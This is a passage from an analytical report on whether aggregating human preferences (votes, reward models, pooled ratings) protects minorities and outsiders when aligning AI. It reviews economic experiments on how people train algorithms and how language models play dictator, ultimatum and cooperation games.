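Unlike a sum of preferences, a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose a policy would give 60 people one unit each and take five units each from 40 others. The group would lose 140 units overall, so an AI that added up their preferences would reject the policy, even if everyone were completely selfish. If the same selfish people voted on it, it would pass by 60 to 40.

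Concern for others can reverse the vote. A member of the majority gains 1, the other 59 winners gain 59 in total, and the losers lose 200 in total. If she puts a weight of w on each other person, the policy is worth 1 + 59w − 200w, or 1 − 141w, to her, so she votes against it if w is above 1/141, or about 0.007. The median Zurich student put a much higher weight, 0.15, on a poorer stranger. Only 11 of the 60 winners need to change sides to defeat the policy.

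If people have a fixed amount of concern to divide among others, however, the majority may still vote for the policy. A total concern of 0.3 divided among the other 99 people is about 0.003 each, so the policy is still worth 0.57 to a member of the majority, and she votes for it. Her total concern would have to be above 0.7 to change her vote. It could be that high if concern grows as group size to the power 0.68, which is Andreoni's average result. Someone who gives one stranger a weight of 0.05 would then have a total concern of about 1.1 for 99 strangers, and would vote against the policy. But a vote protects the 40 only if enough of the majority care about them, which isn't necessary when adding up everyone's gains and losses.

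Outsiders have no votes, so they depend on how much the median voter cares about them. Among 100 people like the Zurich students, about 40 would put a weight of 0.86 on a poorer stranger, 50 would put 0.15, and ten would put roughly 0. Suppose each of them divides that weight equally among 100 outsiders, and a policy would take one unit from each voter and give three to each outsider. Leaving aside the voters' concern for one another, the policy is worth 1.58 to each strong altruist, −0.55 to each moderate one and −1 to each of the rest. These values sum to about +26, but the policy loses by 60 votes to 40 because each vote counts equally, however strongly the voter feels.

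A vote also limits the influence of people who hate. The few hundred enemies who could turn a sum of preferences against a small group of outsiders would lose a vote if a majority of people, or close to it, were mildly kind. They could still win if everyone else was indifferent and did not vote.

### Voting on behalf of later generations

People who are not yet born can't vote on decisions that affect them. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) studied this problem with the Intergenerational Goods Game. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills and passes to a new group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so on average four more follow. The players were American online workers who could earn up to $1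 each. Taking 10 units instead of 20 cost a player about 50 cents, with no financial return.

When the players chose individually, 68% of them took 10 units or fewer, but only four of the 20 first groups preserved the pool, and no pool reached a fourth group. In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until the games ended. In a third version, three players were bound by a vote among themselves while the other two chose their own amounts.

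| How the group decided | First groups that preserved the pool | All groups that did |
|---|---|---|
| Each person chose | 20% | 6% |
| Three voted, two chose freely | 70% | 32% |
| Everyone voted | 100% | 100% |

(The last column includes groups that inherited an empty pool.)

Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose 68% of people are restrained and take 10 units, while the rest take 20. When members of a five-person group choose individually, they preserve the pool only if all five are restrained, which happens about 15% of the time. Under median voting, three restrained members are enough, and a group has at least three 81% of the time. Voting also changed people's behaviour, since 88% of voters proposed 10 units or fewer. At that rate, a group has a restrained majority 99% of the time.

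Hauser and colleagues think more people chose restraint because they no longer feared that others would make their sacrifice pointless. The rules support this explanation. When people choose individually, a player who takes 10 units instead of 20 always gives up 10 units, but saves the pool only if the other four take between 31 and 40 in total. When they vote, changing a proposal from 20 to 10 has no effect unless it moves the median. If it moves the median to 10, the player gets fewer units, but the pool survives. Voters therefore rarely give up units without saving the pool.

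Voters did not need to be very altruistic to choose restraint. If a voter expects later groups to be restrained too, she loses 10 units by preserving the pool, the rest of her group loses 40, and later groups gain 200 on average. She should vote for it if she values a unit for someone else at more than 1/16 of a unit for herself. If she expects the next group to take everything, later people gain only 80 on average, and the threshold rises to 1/4. In other versions, with fewer expected successors or a lower limit on what a group could safely take, between 71% and 94% of groups preserved the pool.

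Partial voting worked much worse because either of the two unbound players could ruin the pool. Hauser and colleagues simulated 10,000 pools by randomly sampling their players' decisions. After 15 groups, 84% of pools survived under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting. An AI that followed a vote would face the same problem if other powerful AIs served owners who had not agreed to be bound by the vote.

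*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) describes a later experiment with 415 people. The researchers lowered the safe limit to 40 units and told some groups only that it was between 30 and 50. Groups that knew the exact limit preserved 17% of pools when members chose individually and 88% when they voted. For groups that knew only the range, the figures were 23% and 85%.

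Balmford and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement came from the voting rule. They sorted people who had not voted into random groups and applied the median rule to their choices. When the limit was known, this raised the share of pools preserved from 19% to 33%. Groups that had voted preserved 90%, so most of the gain came from people choosing more restraint. When the limit was uncertain, the median rule alone raised the share from 8% to 56%, compared with 78% for groups that had voted.

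These results are encouraging about how voting treats outsiders, but the stakes were tiny. Hauser and colleagues also excluded nearly half of their recruits for failing questions about the rules. Outside the laboratory, they found that more democratic countries have more sustainable energy policies, but their sustainability index also rewards cheap and reliable energy, which benefits today's voters.

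The vote succeeded because a majority was already willing to show restraint. If only 40% of people were willing, voting would still help groups of five, which would preserve about 32% of pools instead of 1%. In an electorate of millions, however, that 40% would lose every time, because even a modest majority is almost certain to win, whether it is kind or selfish. The outcome would therefore depend on whether 45% or 55% of people were willing to give something up for outsiders, and the estimates of social preferences are too uncertain to tell us which.

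### Groups that decide together

The players in these games voted without talking to one another. Groups that discuss a question and agree on an answer may choose differently, so these results may not apply if a developer consults panels instead of holding a ballot.

Most experiments have found groups to be more selfish than individuals, but the dictator game has produced conflicting results. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui reported in 1997 that teams gave more than individuals. In 2009, Wolfgang Luhan, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter had the same people decide both alone and in teams, and found that the teams gave less. The most selfish member had the strongest influence on the team's decision. In the ultimatum game, Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv found that groups offered less than individuals and were willing to accept less.

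One explanation is that groups are better at working out which choice earns more. Another is that members give each other excuses for keeping the money. If the most selfish member usually prevails in a discussion, outsiders do worse than under a silent vote, in which the median member decides. Electing someone to decide for the group may not help either, as Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups cooperated less when elected representatives made their decisions.

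This evidence does not show that discussion always makes people less generous. A team in these games divides money between itself and an outsider, so its members share an interest in keeping it. A panel advising on an AI's principles may have nothing to gain from the answer, so it might talk mostly about what is fair.

### An AI trained to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested what an AI would do if its only goal was to be popular. They used a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three each received the same amount, between two and ten. Players could pay coins into a fund, which grew by 60% and was then divided among them by a referee. After playing under two referees, they voted on which one they wanted for a final set of rounds,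 also played for money.

Training an AI on live games would have taken too long, so the researchers first trained neural networks to copy how thousands of people had played. These simulated players then took part in huge numbers of games, while the AI adjusted its way of dividing the fund to win more of their votes. Finally, new groups of people compared its rule with three standard ones:

| Standard rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the AI's rule instead |
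|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player paid in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player paid in | 54.5% |

The AI's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, so a poor player who contributed both her coins did well. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of what they had. It also won 63.3% of the votes against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for up to an hour and paid £2 per vote. It did worst when three players had two coins each and the fourth had ten. In those games, only 43.5% preferred it to the liberal egalitarian rule.

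The AI probably treated free riders harshly because this made players contribute more, which left more to share out. Koster and colleagues instead take the harshness as a sign that people like rules that punish free riders. But the simulated players used in training voted only on how much they themselves received from the fund, relative to the coins they started with, so the AI cannot have learned from their votes that people enjoy seeing free riders punished.

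The real voters seem to have been fairly selfish too. Their own payoffs predicted their votes better than other players' payoffs or how equal the outcome was. When the researchers asked them to compare the referees, their answers about which would leave them personally better off predicted their votes best. Their answers about which was fairer also predicted their votes, but less strongly. The AI therefore learned to be fair mainly because fair outcomes left voters better off, and the votes gave it little information about how much people cared for one another.

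The researchers also trained a rival AI on simulated players who learned to earn as much as possible for themselves, though they voted by the same formula as before. When players started with unequal amounts, the rival paid mostly the three poorer players and neglected the richest. Real people in the richest player's position soon stopped paying in, which left less for everyone. The original AI won 57.2% of the votes when compared against the rival, but the two were about equally popular when all four players started with ten coins.

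The majority in this game had a selfish reason to treat the richest player well, because it needed that player's money. Workers who can strike and taxpayers who can leave are protected in the same way. Pigs and future people have nothing to withhold, so an AI that maximised votes would have no such reason to look after them. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour majorities over minorities, and suggest adding protections like those minorities have in law.

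Later work has mostly improved the training method. The review *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called HCMD-zero that needs no standard rules to compete against. It starts by dividing the fund at random, learns from people's votes, and tries again with new players. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. Tacchetti and colleagues say this research is still largely a proof of concept. They warn that people who know their choices are training an AI may try to steer it, and that votes leave out the discussion and institutions that real democracies depend on.

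### How a reward model counts votes

Commercial developers rarely hold votes, but they do something similar when they fit a reward model to people's ratings. In the model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If 60% of ratings favour A, the best-fitting d is about 0.41. The result is the same whether 60% of raters always choose A or every rater chooses it 60% of the time.

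With more than two answers, the scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the probability that it beats another answer picked at random. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model fitted to many people's pooled ratings ranks answers by their Borda scores, provided there are plenty of ratings and the model is flexible enough to give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that training then makes answers with high Borda scores more likely, to a degree that also depends on how likely the original system was to produce them.

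Borda's rule can reject an answer that most people rank first. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C. Its average of 70% is the highest score, so B is chosen. This could be a sensible compromise, because nobody ranks B last. But if the developer had left out C, A would have won.

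Raters' mistakes also give the model some information about how strongly they feel. Suppose raters compare the policy that makes 60 people one unit better off and 40 people five units worse off with having no policy, and choose according to the formula from the beginning of the report, in which β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 1, each of the 60 supports the policy only 73% of the time, because they have little at stake, while each of the 40 opposes it more than 99% of the time. The policy then wins 44% of comparisons and gets the lower score, as it would if gains and losses were added up. At β = 5, almost everyone reliably picks the option they prefer, and the policy wins 60%. It starts to win a majority when β passes about 1.6. More careful raters can therefore give a developer a worse picture of what people want overall, because their choices look much the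 same whether their preferences are weak or strong.

This also affects outsiders. If two answers differ only in how they treat hens, raters who don't care about hens will choose more or less at random and cancel each other out. If 90% of raters are indifferent, 7% prefer the kinder answer and 3% prefer the crueller one, the kinder answer wins 52% of the ratings. A small, caring minority can therefore decide which answer wins, as long as the kinder answer is no worse for everyone else. If it is even slightly less useful to the 90%, and they notice, they will outvote the minority.

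### How much satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly these methods do in the worst case. They define distortion as the highest average utility a system could give people divided by the average it does give them. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and distortion depends on β, which measures how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, a rater chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time.

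Even with unlimited ratings, some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose that β = 5 and about 9% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the other 91% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. The special answer then wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, because the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly. The ratings therefore don't distinguish the special answer from the rest, even though it gives people about 2.5 times as much utility on average.

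Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 in such cases. Nash learning reaches this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. Borda's rule has a weaker guarantee. At β = 5, its distortion is at most 6.4, compared with at most 2.5 for Nash learning.

Reward models can do much worse than Borda's rule in practice, because developers usually limit how far training can move a system from its original behaviour. Suppose 97% of raters value answer A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. If the developer mostly compares A and B with C, then at β = 5 B wins 3.6% of its comparisons and A wins 3.2%, so B gets the higher score. This matters if the original system almost never produced C, because the limit then keeps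 training from moving it to C. Training instead pushes it towards B, which only the 3% value and which has an average utility of 0.03, rather than A, which has 0.19. Gölz and colleagues show that such losses can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

These are worst cases, and real disagreements may be milder. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examined people's choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, deciding whom to save in trolley problems, and picking answers from language models. They show that, under certain assumptions, a system trained on pooled ratings affects people the same way as one that picks a random rater for each question and follows that rater's choice. In the example with 60 winners and 40 losers, such a system would adopt the policy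 about 60% of the time if raters were reliable. The average loss would be 84 units, compared with 140 for a system that always followed the majority.

In theory, when a few people care intensely and the great majority mildly disagree, picking raters at random can lose almost all the welfare that maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would achieve. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this did not happen in their four datasets. In the choices about kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on which considerations counted in a patient's or recipient's favour but differed in how strongly they felt about them. They disagreed more fundamentally about trolley problems and language models. Some of the 2,387 people who rated language models' answers would have been better off with a system that chose at random, even compared with one that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities.

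Ignoring the strength of people's preferences also has the advantage of making lying pointless. The 60 winners could claim to gain ten units each if an AI added up reported gains and losses, but exaggerating would achieve nothing if it recorded only which side they were on. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when raters reliably choose the option they prefer, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences to a system trained on pooled ratings. A developer who wants to measure intensity needs a method that people can't easily exploit.

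Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose limiting how much any one person can lose. The developer maximises the sum as before, but gives extra weight to anybody who would otherwise fall below a chosen minimum. In the language model data, this removed the worst outcomes, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose. Most of that decline came from protecting a few people whose preferences were very different from everyone else's.

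A minimum of this kind would help the 40 losers, because the AI would have to reject any policy that harmed them too much, but it would do less for outsiders. In the trolley problems, "welfare" means how well the AI's decisions match the preferences of the people who answered the questions, so the minimum would not protect the people on the track.

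## What people teach an AI, and how trained models share money

Adding up preferences, holding a vote and training a reward model all treat people's choices as fixed. But people may choose differently if they know an AI will learn from their choices, and differently again if they know a hundred others are teaching the same AI. Two groups of researchers have tested this with the dictator and ultimatum games. Others have had trained AI models play the games, which gives some idea of what current training produces.

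### One trainer or a hundred

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) studied whether people become more selfish as their share of an AI's training data shrinks. Pivotality is their word for how much one person's choice determines the outcome.

Students in Frankfurt took part online in pairs. Each first spent about seven minutes searching blocks of zeros and ones for particular sequences, so both members of a pair had helped earn the money. One then became the dictator and made 30 choices between two ways of dividing it, much like those Bruhin's team used in Zurich. The researchers paid out one of the 30 choices, picked at random.

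An algorithm made a 31st choice by predicting what the dictator would have picked. This choice was worth as much to the players as the payment from the first 30. The algorithm was a random forest of ten simple decision trees, which each learned from a random part of the data and then voted on the answer. When the researchers trained it on four fifths of each dictator's choices and tested it on the rest, it got 84% right. Always guessing the selfish option would have got about 74% right.

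Every dictator knew that the algorithm would learn from these choices. The four treatments differed in who else trained it and whose money it then divided. The percentages below cover only the choices in which one option paid the dictator more and the other paid the receiver more.

| Who trained the algorithm | Whose money it divided | Selfish choices | β | Weight on a poorer receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
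| The dictator alone | The dictator's own pair | 66.0% | 0.394 | 0.65 |
| The dictator and one other | Both dictators' pairs | 80.1% | 0.246 | 0.33 |
| The dictator and 99 others | The dictator's own pair | 80.3% | 0.253 | 0.34 |
| The dictator alone | A different pair | 68.5% | 0.382 | 0.62 |

Suppose Ann is a typical dictator and Ben is her receiver. When Ben was poorer than Ann, she would have paid up to 65 cents to give him $1 if she trained the algorithm alone, but only up to 34 cents if she supplied 1% of the data. When Ben was richer, the weight she put on his payoff also fell, from about 0.09 to −0.05, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

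This is odd, because Ann's own 30 choices affected Ben in the same way in every treatment. When she supplied 1% of the data, she was much less responsible for the algorithm but just as responsible for what Ben received directly from her choices. Training the algorithm by herself roughly doubles what each choice is worth to both Ann and Ben, so someone who put a fixed weight on Ben's money would have chosen the same way in both cases. Sharing responsibility for the algorithm seems to have made people feel less responsible for the direct effects of their own choices, too.

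Money could still explain why dictators with 1% of the data were more selfish. They had almost no influence on their own payment in the 31st round, so they might have taken more in the first 30 to make up for it. Klockmann and colleagues tested this with a treatment in which each dictator alone trained an algorithm that divided money between two strangers, while someone else's choices determined the dictator's own 31st payment. These dictators had no financial reason to train the algorithm one way or another, but were fully responsible for what it did. If losing financial influence made people selfish, they should have behaved like the dictators with 1% of the data. Instead, they behaved almost exactly like those who trained an algorithm for themselves, which suggests that responsibility was what mattered.

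Dictators who supplied half the training data were as selfish as those who supplied 1%. If this result is reliable, people become more selfish as soon as one other person also supplies data, and adding more people doesn't increase the effect. That would be mildly reassuring about commercial AI systems, whose raters each supply far less than 1% of the data. It would also mean that a developer couldn't solve the problem by hiring fewer raters.

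### How solid the result is

The four groups had only 29 to 34 dictators each, most of them students of economics or related subjects. The rise in selfish choices was 14 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 26 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time (p = 0.019), and a fall in β as large as the one from 0.394 to 0.253 about 5% of the time. With controls for age, gender, field and length of study, the effect on selfish choices was significant only at a looser threshold. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to overestimate its size.

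Results from the shared treatment also need caution because the researchers collected data from 61 dictators, partly for a second project, but analysed only the 34 who took part during the same period as the other groups.

The pattern's consistency counts in its favour. The selfish share is 67% when we pool the two groups who trained an algorithm alone and 80% when we pool the two who shared the job, a gap of more than three standard errors. However, this pooling seems natural only after seeing the results, since Klockmann and colleagues had predicted that people training an algorithm for another pair would be more selfish too.

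All these figures come from the working paper. The journal version, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025), reaches the same conclusion and adds that the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions.

A pooled algorithm can also be more selfish than the people who trained it. If 80% of dictators took the selfish option in a particular choice, nearly all the trees would vote for it, and the generous 20% would have no influence. The same would happen at 66%, so for many choices the extra selfishness among dictators would not change the algorithm's behaviour. It would matter most where the dictators were almost evenly split. In a simple sum of many people's preferences, the extra selfishness would hurt outsiders mainly if each person has a fixed amount of concern to spread.

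### Training for people who come later

Algorithms trained by people today will also affect people in the future. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used the same 30 choices to study this. In one treatment, the dictator's choices also trained an algorithm that would divide money between two future participants. In another, the current pair received half of what the algorithm gave the future pair, so the dictator gained if the algorithm favoured the future dictator. Neither treatment made people more or less generous.

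Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) found that people who knew their training would affect a later generation behaved more generously if the algorithm's future choices could also harm them. A rater can easily imagine being harmed by an AI's decision about loans or medical treatment, but doesn't face the risks that an AI's decisions pose to hens or to people born in the 24th century. This motive therefore gives outsiders much less protection than it gives the people whose preferences the AI counts.

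### Giving up money to teach fairness

In other experiments, people became fairer when they knew they were training an AI. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people played 24 rounds of the ultimatum game online, always as the responder. They received offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. About half the participants were told that their answers would train an AI they would encounter in a later session. In every round, they saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from that offer.

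People who were training the AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than people who had heard nothing about training, but both groups treated higher offers the same way. It made no difference whether the offer came from a person or a machine.

People may have done this for selfish reasons, since an AI that learned they reject low offers might make them better ones when they met it again. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with about 335 people, some of whom trained an AI that only other participants would meet. These people rejected low offers as often as those who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than people who were not training an AI.

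Participants gave up very little money when they rejected an offer. The researchers paid 5% of what a participant earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an offer of $3 meant a one in 24 chance of losing 15 cents, an average loss of less than a cent. Responders reject fewer unfair offers when the stakes are high, and Treiman and colleagues accept that people might stop teaching fairness if it cost them more.

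The effect held up in the later paper *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. Participants who had trained an AI still rejected more low offers when they returned to play again, even though they knew that no AI would learn from them this time. The researchers think the participants had formed a habit. Kool warns in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024) that the motive is unclear, because the team did not ask people why they chose as they did. The training may only have brought out an existing dislike of unfair offers.

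*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), a follow-up study, supports Kool's caution. It reversed the AI's role, so that the AI learned to answer proposals instead of making them. If Ann accepts every offer of $1, for example, the AI learns to do the same, and in the next session it will accept $1 when she proposes to keep $9. Accepting low offers would therefore have earned participants more money immediately and later. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following intuition and had not worked out how the training would affect them.

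Rejecting an unfair offer isn't the same as being kind. If Ben turns down $2 out of $10, the proposer loses $8. An AI that learned to make offers from Ben's answers might become more generous, because he rejects low offers. If it learned to answer offers by copying him, it would become more likely to destroy other people's money. If it used his answers to estimate α, it would infer that he puts a more negative weight on richer people, even though he may have meant to teach it fairness.

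### Why the results point different ways

Both effects could be real, because the two sets of experiments tested different things. Everyone in Frankfurt knew they were training an algorithm, and the researchers varied how many others were also training it. Treiman and colleagues varied whether people were training an AI, and did not tell them that it would also learn from others. Ann might become fairer when she learns that an AI is learning from her choices, then less fair when she hears that it is also learning from 99 other people. Neither team varied both things in the same experiment.

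Selfishness also meant something different in each game. A selfish dictator keeps more money without having been provoked, whereas a responder with a low offer has just been treated badly, and rejecting it satisfies her anger as well as her sense of fairness. The Frankfurt students had more money to lose by being decent, since their choices decided most of their average earnings of €14.25. They also saw no webcam icon reminding them of the AI before every choice, and were about 25 years old on average, compared with 38 in the ultimatum games.

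Real raters, like the Frankfurt students, share the job with many others. But a rater who compares two answers to somebody else's question usually has no money to keep, so feeling less responsible may not make her choose selfishly. It might instead make her careless, to save effort. She might pick the more polished answer without checking whether it would harm anyone. Neither set of experiments tested this.

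Klockmann and colleagues conclude that developers should build explicit ethical guidelines into their systems rather than just add up people's choices. They describe a dilemma in which training an AI on more people's data makes it more democratic but also more selfish. Developers could also try to make each rater feel responsible, perhaps by showing how a particular rating changed the system's behaviour, though this could be hard to do truthfully if any one rating changes almost nothing.

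### How the models play

People seem to hold an AI to the same standard as a person. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated how appropriate different gifts would be in a dictator game. Ratings rose steadily from a gift of nothing to a gift of 5 units, which was rated highest whether the dictator was a person or a language model. Yet the most common choice in Engel's data is to give nothing. A reward model learns what people approve of in an AI's answers, so it could make a system more generous than the people who rated it.

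The language models that researchers have tested do not share money the way people do. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), no model matched the human benchmark for dictator gifts. In prisoner's dilemmas, people typically cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, but every model either cooperated far more than that or never cooperated. In repeated public goods games, people usually pay in less as the rounds go by, because they see others paying little. Only one of the 11 models with complete results reduced its payments over time, while seven paid in more at the end than at the start.

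Being able to punish others usually raises contributions among people, but among the nine models for which the researchers could make the comparison, it lowered final contributions in four, by as much as 53% of the money each player started with. A model can look generous in one game and then respond badly to a small change in the rules, so these models can't be described as simply kinder or more selfish than people.

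Models from different companies also behave very differently. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. This compares large models with small ones, so it doesn't separate the effect of the company from the effect of size. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the money, compared with a human average of 40%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In purely competitive games, models from all the companies played similarly.

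Even one company's models can change quickly. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports results from the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share and end the game, or pass and let the total grow. In a version with a fair final division, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 always passed. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the money from the third turn onwards. Under standard game theory, a selfish player who expects the other to be selfish too should take early. The newer model may therefore be better at game theory, less cooperative, or both.

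Estimates of a model's social preferences can easily mislead. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemma accepted any positive offer in the ultimatum game. The paper gives it a β of 0.542 and, in the notation used for people above, an α of −0.454. It concludes that Gemma dislikes being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern. But someone with an α of −0.454 should reject every offer below about 24% of the money, so this α can't describe a model that accepts any positive offer. It is also almost the same as the average of −0.467 that Nunnari and Pozzi found for people. If either number is unusual, it is the β, which would lead a dictator to share equally.

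### The most common answer

A model could match the average person and still miss most of the differences between people. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, compared people with eight language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The models played seven roles in five games, including the dictator game, and answered 50 times in each role. Across the seven roles, the models' answers clustered too closely around the most common human answer.

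One way to score how human a model seems is to pick one of its answers and one person's answer at random, and see which is more common among people. Several of the models score higher than real people on this measure. On Engel's figures, a dictator who always kept everything would win 64% of these comparisons and draw the rest, because keeping everything is the most common single choice, even though 64% of people give something.

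Always choosing the most common answer also aggregates preferences, but it lets the largest group win even if that group is a minority. If 36% of people keep everything and the rest give many different amounts, the AI keeps everything. An AI that followed the average would give 28% of the money.

Saxena and colleagues also tested decision models, a new kind of AI that gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing an answer. In 79 of 80 comparisons, the four leading decision models came closer than the language models to the full range of human choices, though they were worse at finding the most common choice. This makes them useful for predicting how a population will behave. But an AI that has to divide one sum of money must still turn the probabilities into a single decision. If it picks the likeliest option, the largest group's choice again decides the outcome. If it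 picks at random according to the probabilities, it acts like the system that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe, which follows a randomly chosen rater.

### Changing the wording or the role

Models' answers can depend on how researchers ask the question. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models divided goods in ways that did not match human preferences. Some models also answered very differently when they chose from a list of divisions than when they proposed their own. People's choices also depend on the options they are given, as Bardsley's experiments showed. But the developer or user who writes a model's prompt may also decide what role the model plays.

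*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word. In the basic prompt, the model is a decision maker who chooses how much of $100 to give a partner. One variant adds the word "generous" before "decision maker", and another adds "selfish". Everything else is the same, so any difference in the model's internal activity must come from that word.

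Researchers can use such differences to look for internal features connected with generosity. A feature found this way might only detect the word "generous" in the prompt and have no effect on what the model does when it hasn't been asked to be generous. To check, researchers can artificially strengthen the feature while using the basic prompt and see whether the model gives more. If it does, the feature influences giving, at least in this game. The result wouldn't show whether training on human ratings produced the feature, because a model can also learn what generosity is from novels.

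In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested longer role descriptions by giving models 24 sets of priorities. Each set specified how much the model should care about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models' behaviour broadly reflected these instructions, though how closely varied between models and games.

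The same researchers then asked whether a model's answers in simple tests predict its behavior in more complicated ones. They gave the models 15 standard tests of preferences, some of them similar to the dictator game, and three longer games in which players paid into a shared fund, tried to prevent a shared loss or harvested a shared resource. A model may fail to cooperate because its preferences give no weight to others or because it plans badly, so the researchers estimated both its preferences and its typical mistakes.

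Models' preferences in the simple tests did not consistently predict their behaviour in the longer games. Their behaviour in one long game did help predict their behaviour in another, so they were not just choosing at random. The students in Zurich were easier to predict, because their choices in simple games predicted fairly well whether they would repay trust. So a model's gift in a dictator game is probably a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere than a person's gift.

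### What a generous answer costs

When a language model answers "50" in a dictator game, it loses nothing, and usually no partner receives the money. People dividing £1 gave about as much when the money was imaginary as when it was real, but they knew what a pound was worth to them. A model has no use for money, so its answer would not show a willingness to sacrifice even if the payment were real.

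The model may also know the right answer. Economists have been writing about these games for decades, and Saxena and colleagues think it likely that the models they tested had met the published results in training. A student who has read that half is the fair offer can write "half" in an exam without being a generous person. (The models' uneven results show that knowing the literature doesn't settle how a model will play.)

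Another limitation of the dictator game is that the model divides money between itself and someone else, while an AI assistant working for Ann would more often have to weigh her interests against Ben's. A model that gives away half of its imaginary $100 might still book Ann the last appointment at a clinic without considering that Ben needs it more. It might also be too generous with her money. To find out whether it gives equal regard to the people whose interests it considers, researchers would have to see how it treats Ann and Ben when they really stand to gain or lose. They would also have to test how it treats outsiders, such as a hen whose interests nobody in the conversation has mentioned.

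Even if a model passed all these tests, its kindness might not come from aggregated human preferences, because ratings are only one of the things that shape it. Models first learn from an enormous amount of text, which contains a great deal of moral advice. Developers then choose the raters, tell them what to look for, and write principles for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. If a developer writes that a model should care about people outside the conversation, and the model does so, its behaviour shows that the instruction worked but is little evidence of what the ratings alone would have produced.

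Differences between models suggest that a developer's decisions can matter more than the preferences of humanity as a whole. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 played the centipede game very differently, although people's preferences can't have changed much in the few months between them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also differ far more than most human societies do from each other. Some of these differences may come from the choice of raters or from the models' size and skill, so they don't show that written principles are the cause.

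A developer could separate these influences by training one copy of a model only on ratings, another only on written principles and a third on both. Each copy would then divide real money between its user and a stranger. If the ratings-only copy gave strangers about as much weight as the raters did in their own games, aggregation would have reproduced ordinary human conduct. If it gave strangers more weight than that, the raters would have taught it to behave better than they do.

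## Asking people to judge impartially or on reflection

People who keep most of the money in a dictator game may still believe they ought to share it. Most of these experiments measure what people do when generosity costs them money, so a defender of preference aggregation can reply that the experiments measure the wrong preferences, and that an AI should instead combine people's judgments about what is right, which may be kinder than their choices.

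In the 1955 paper that contains his theorem, Harsanyi distinguished between personal and ethical preferences. A person's personal preferences are whatever actually guides their choices, including selfishness and love for their own children. Their ethical preferences are what they would prefer on impersonal grounds alone. He suggested that people could find their ethical preferences by imagining that they had an equal chance of ending up in anybody's position. Someone who did this and obeyed expected utility theory would choose whatever gave people the highest average utility.

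Almås (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, puts both kinds of preference into one formula. Suppose Ann divides a sum X with Ben and keeps y. Leaving out a term for efficiency, her utility is

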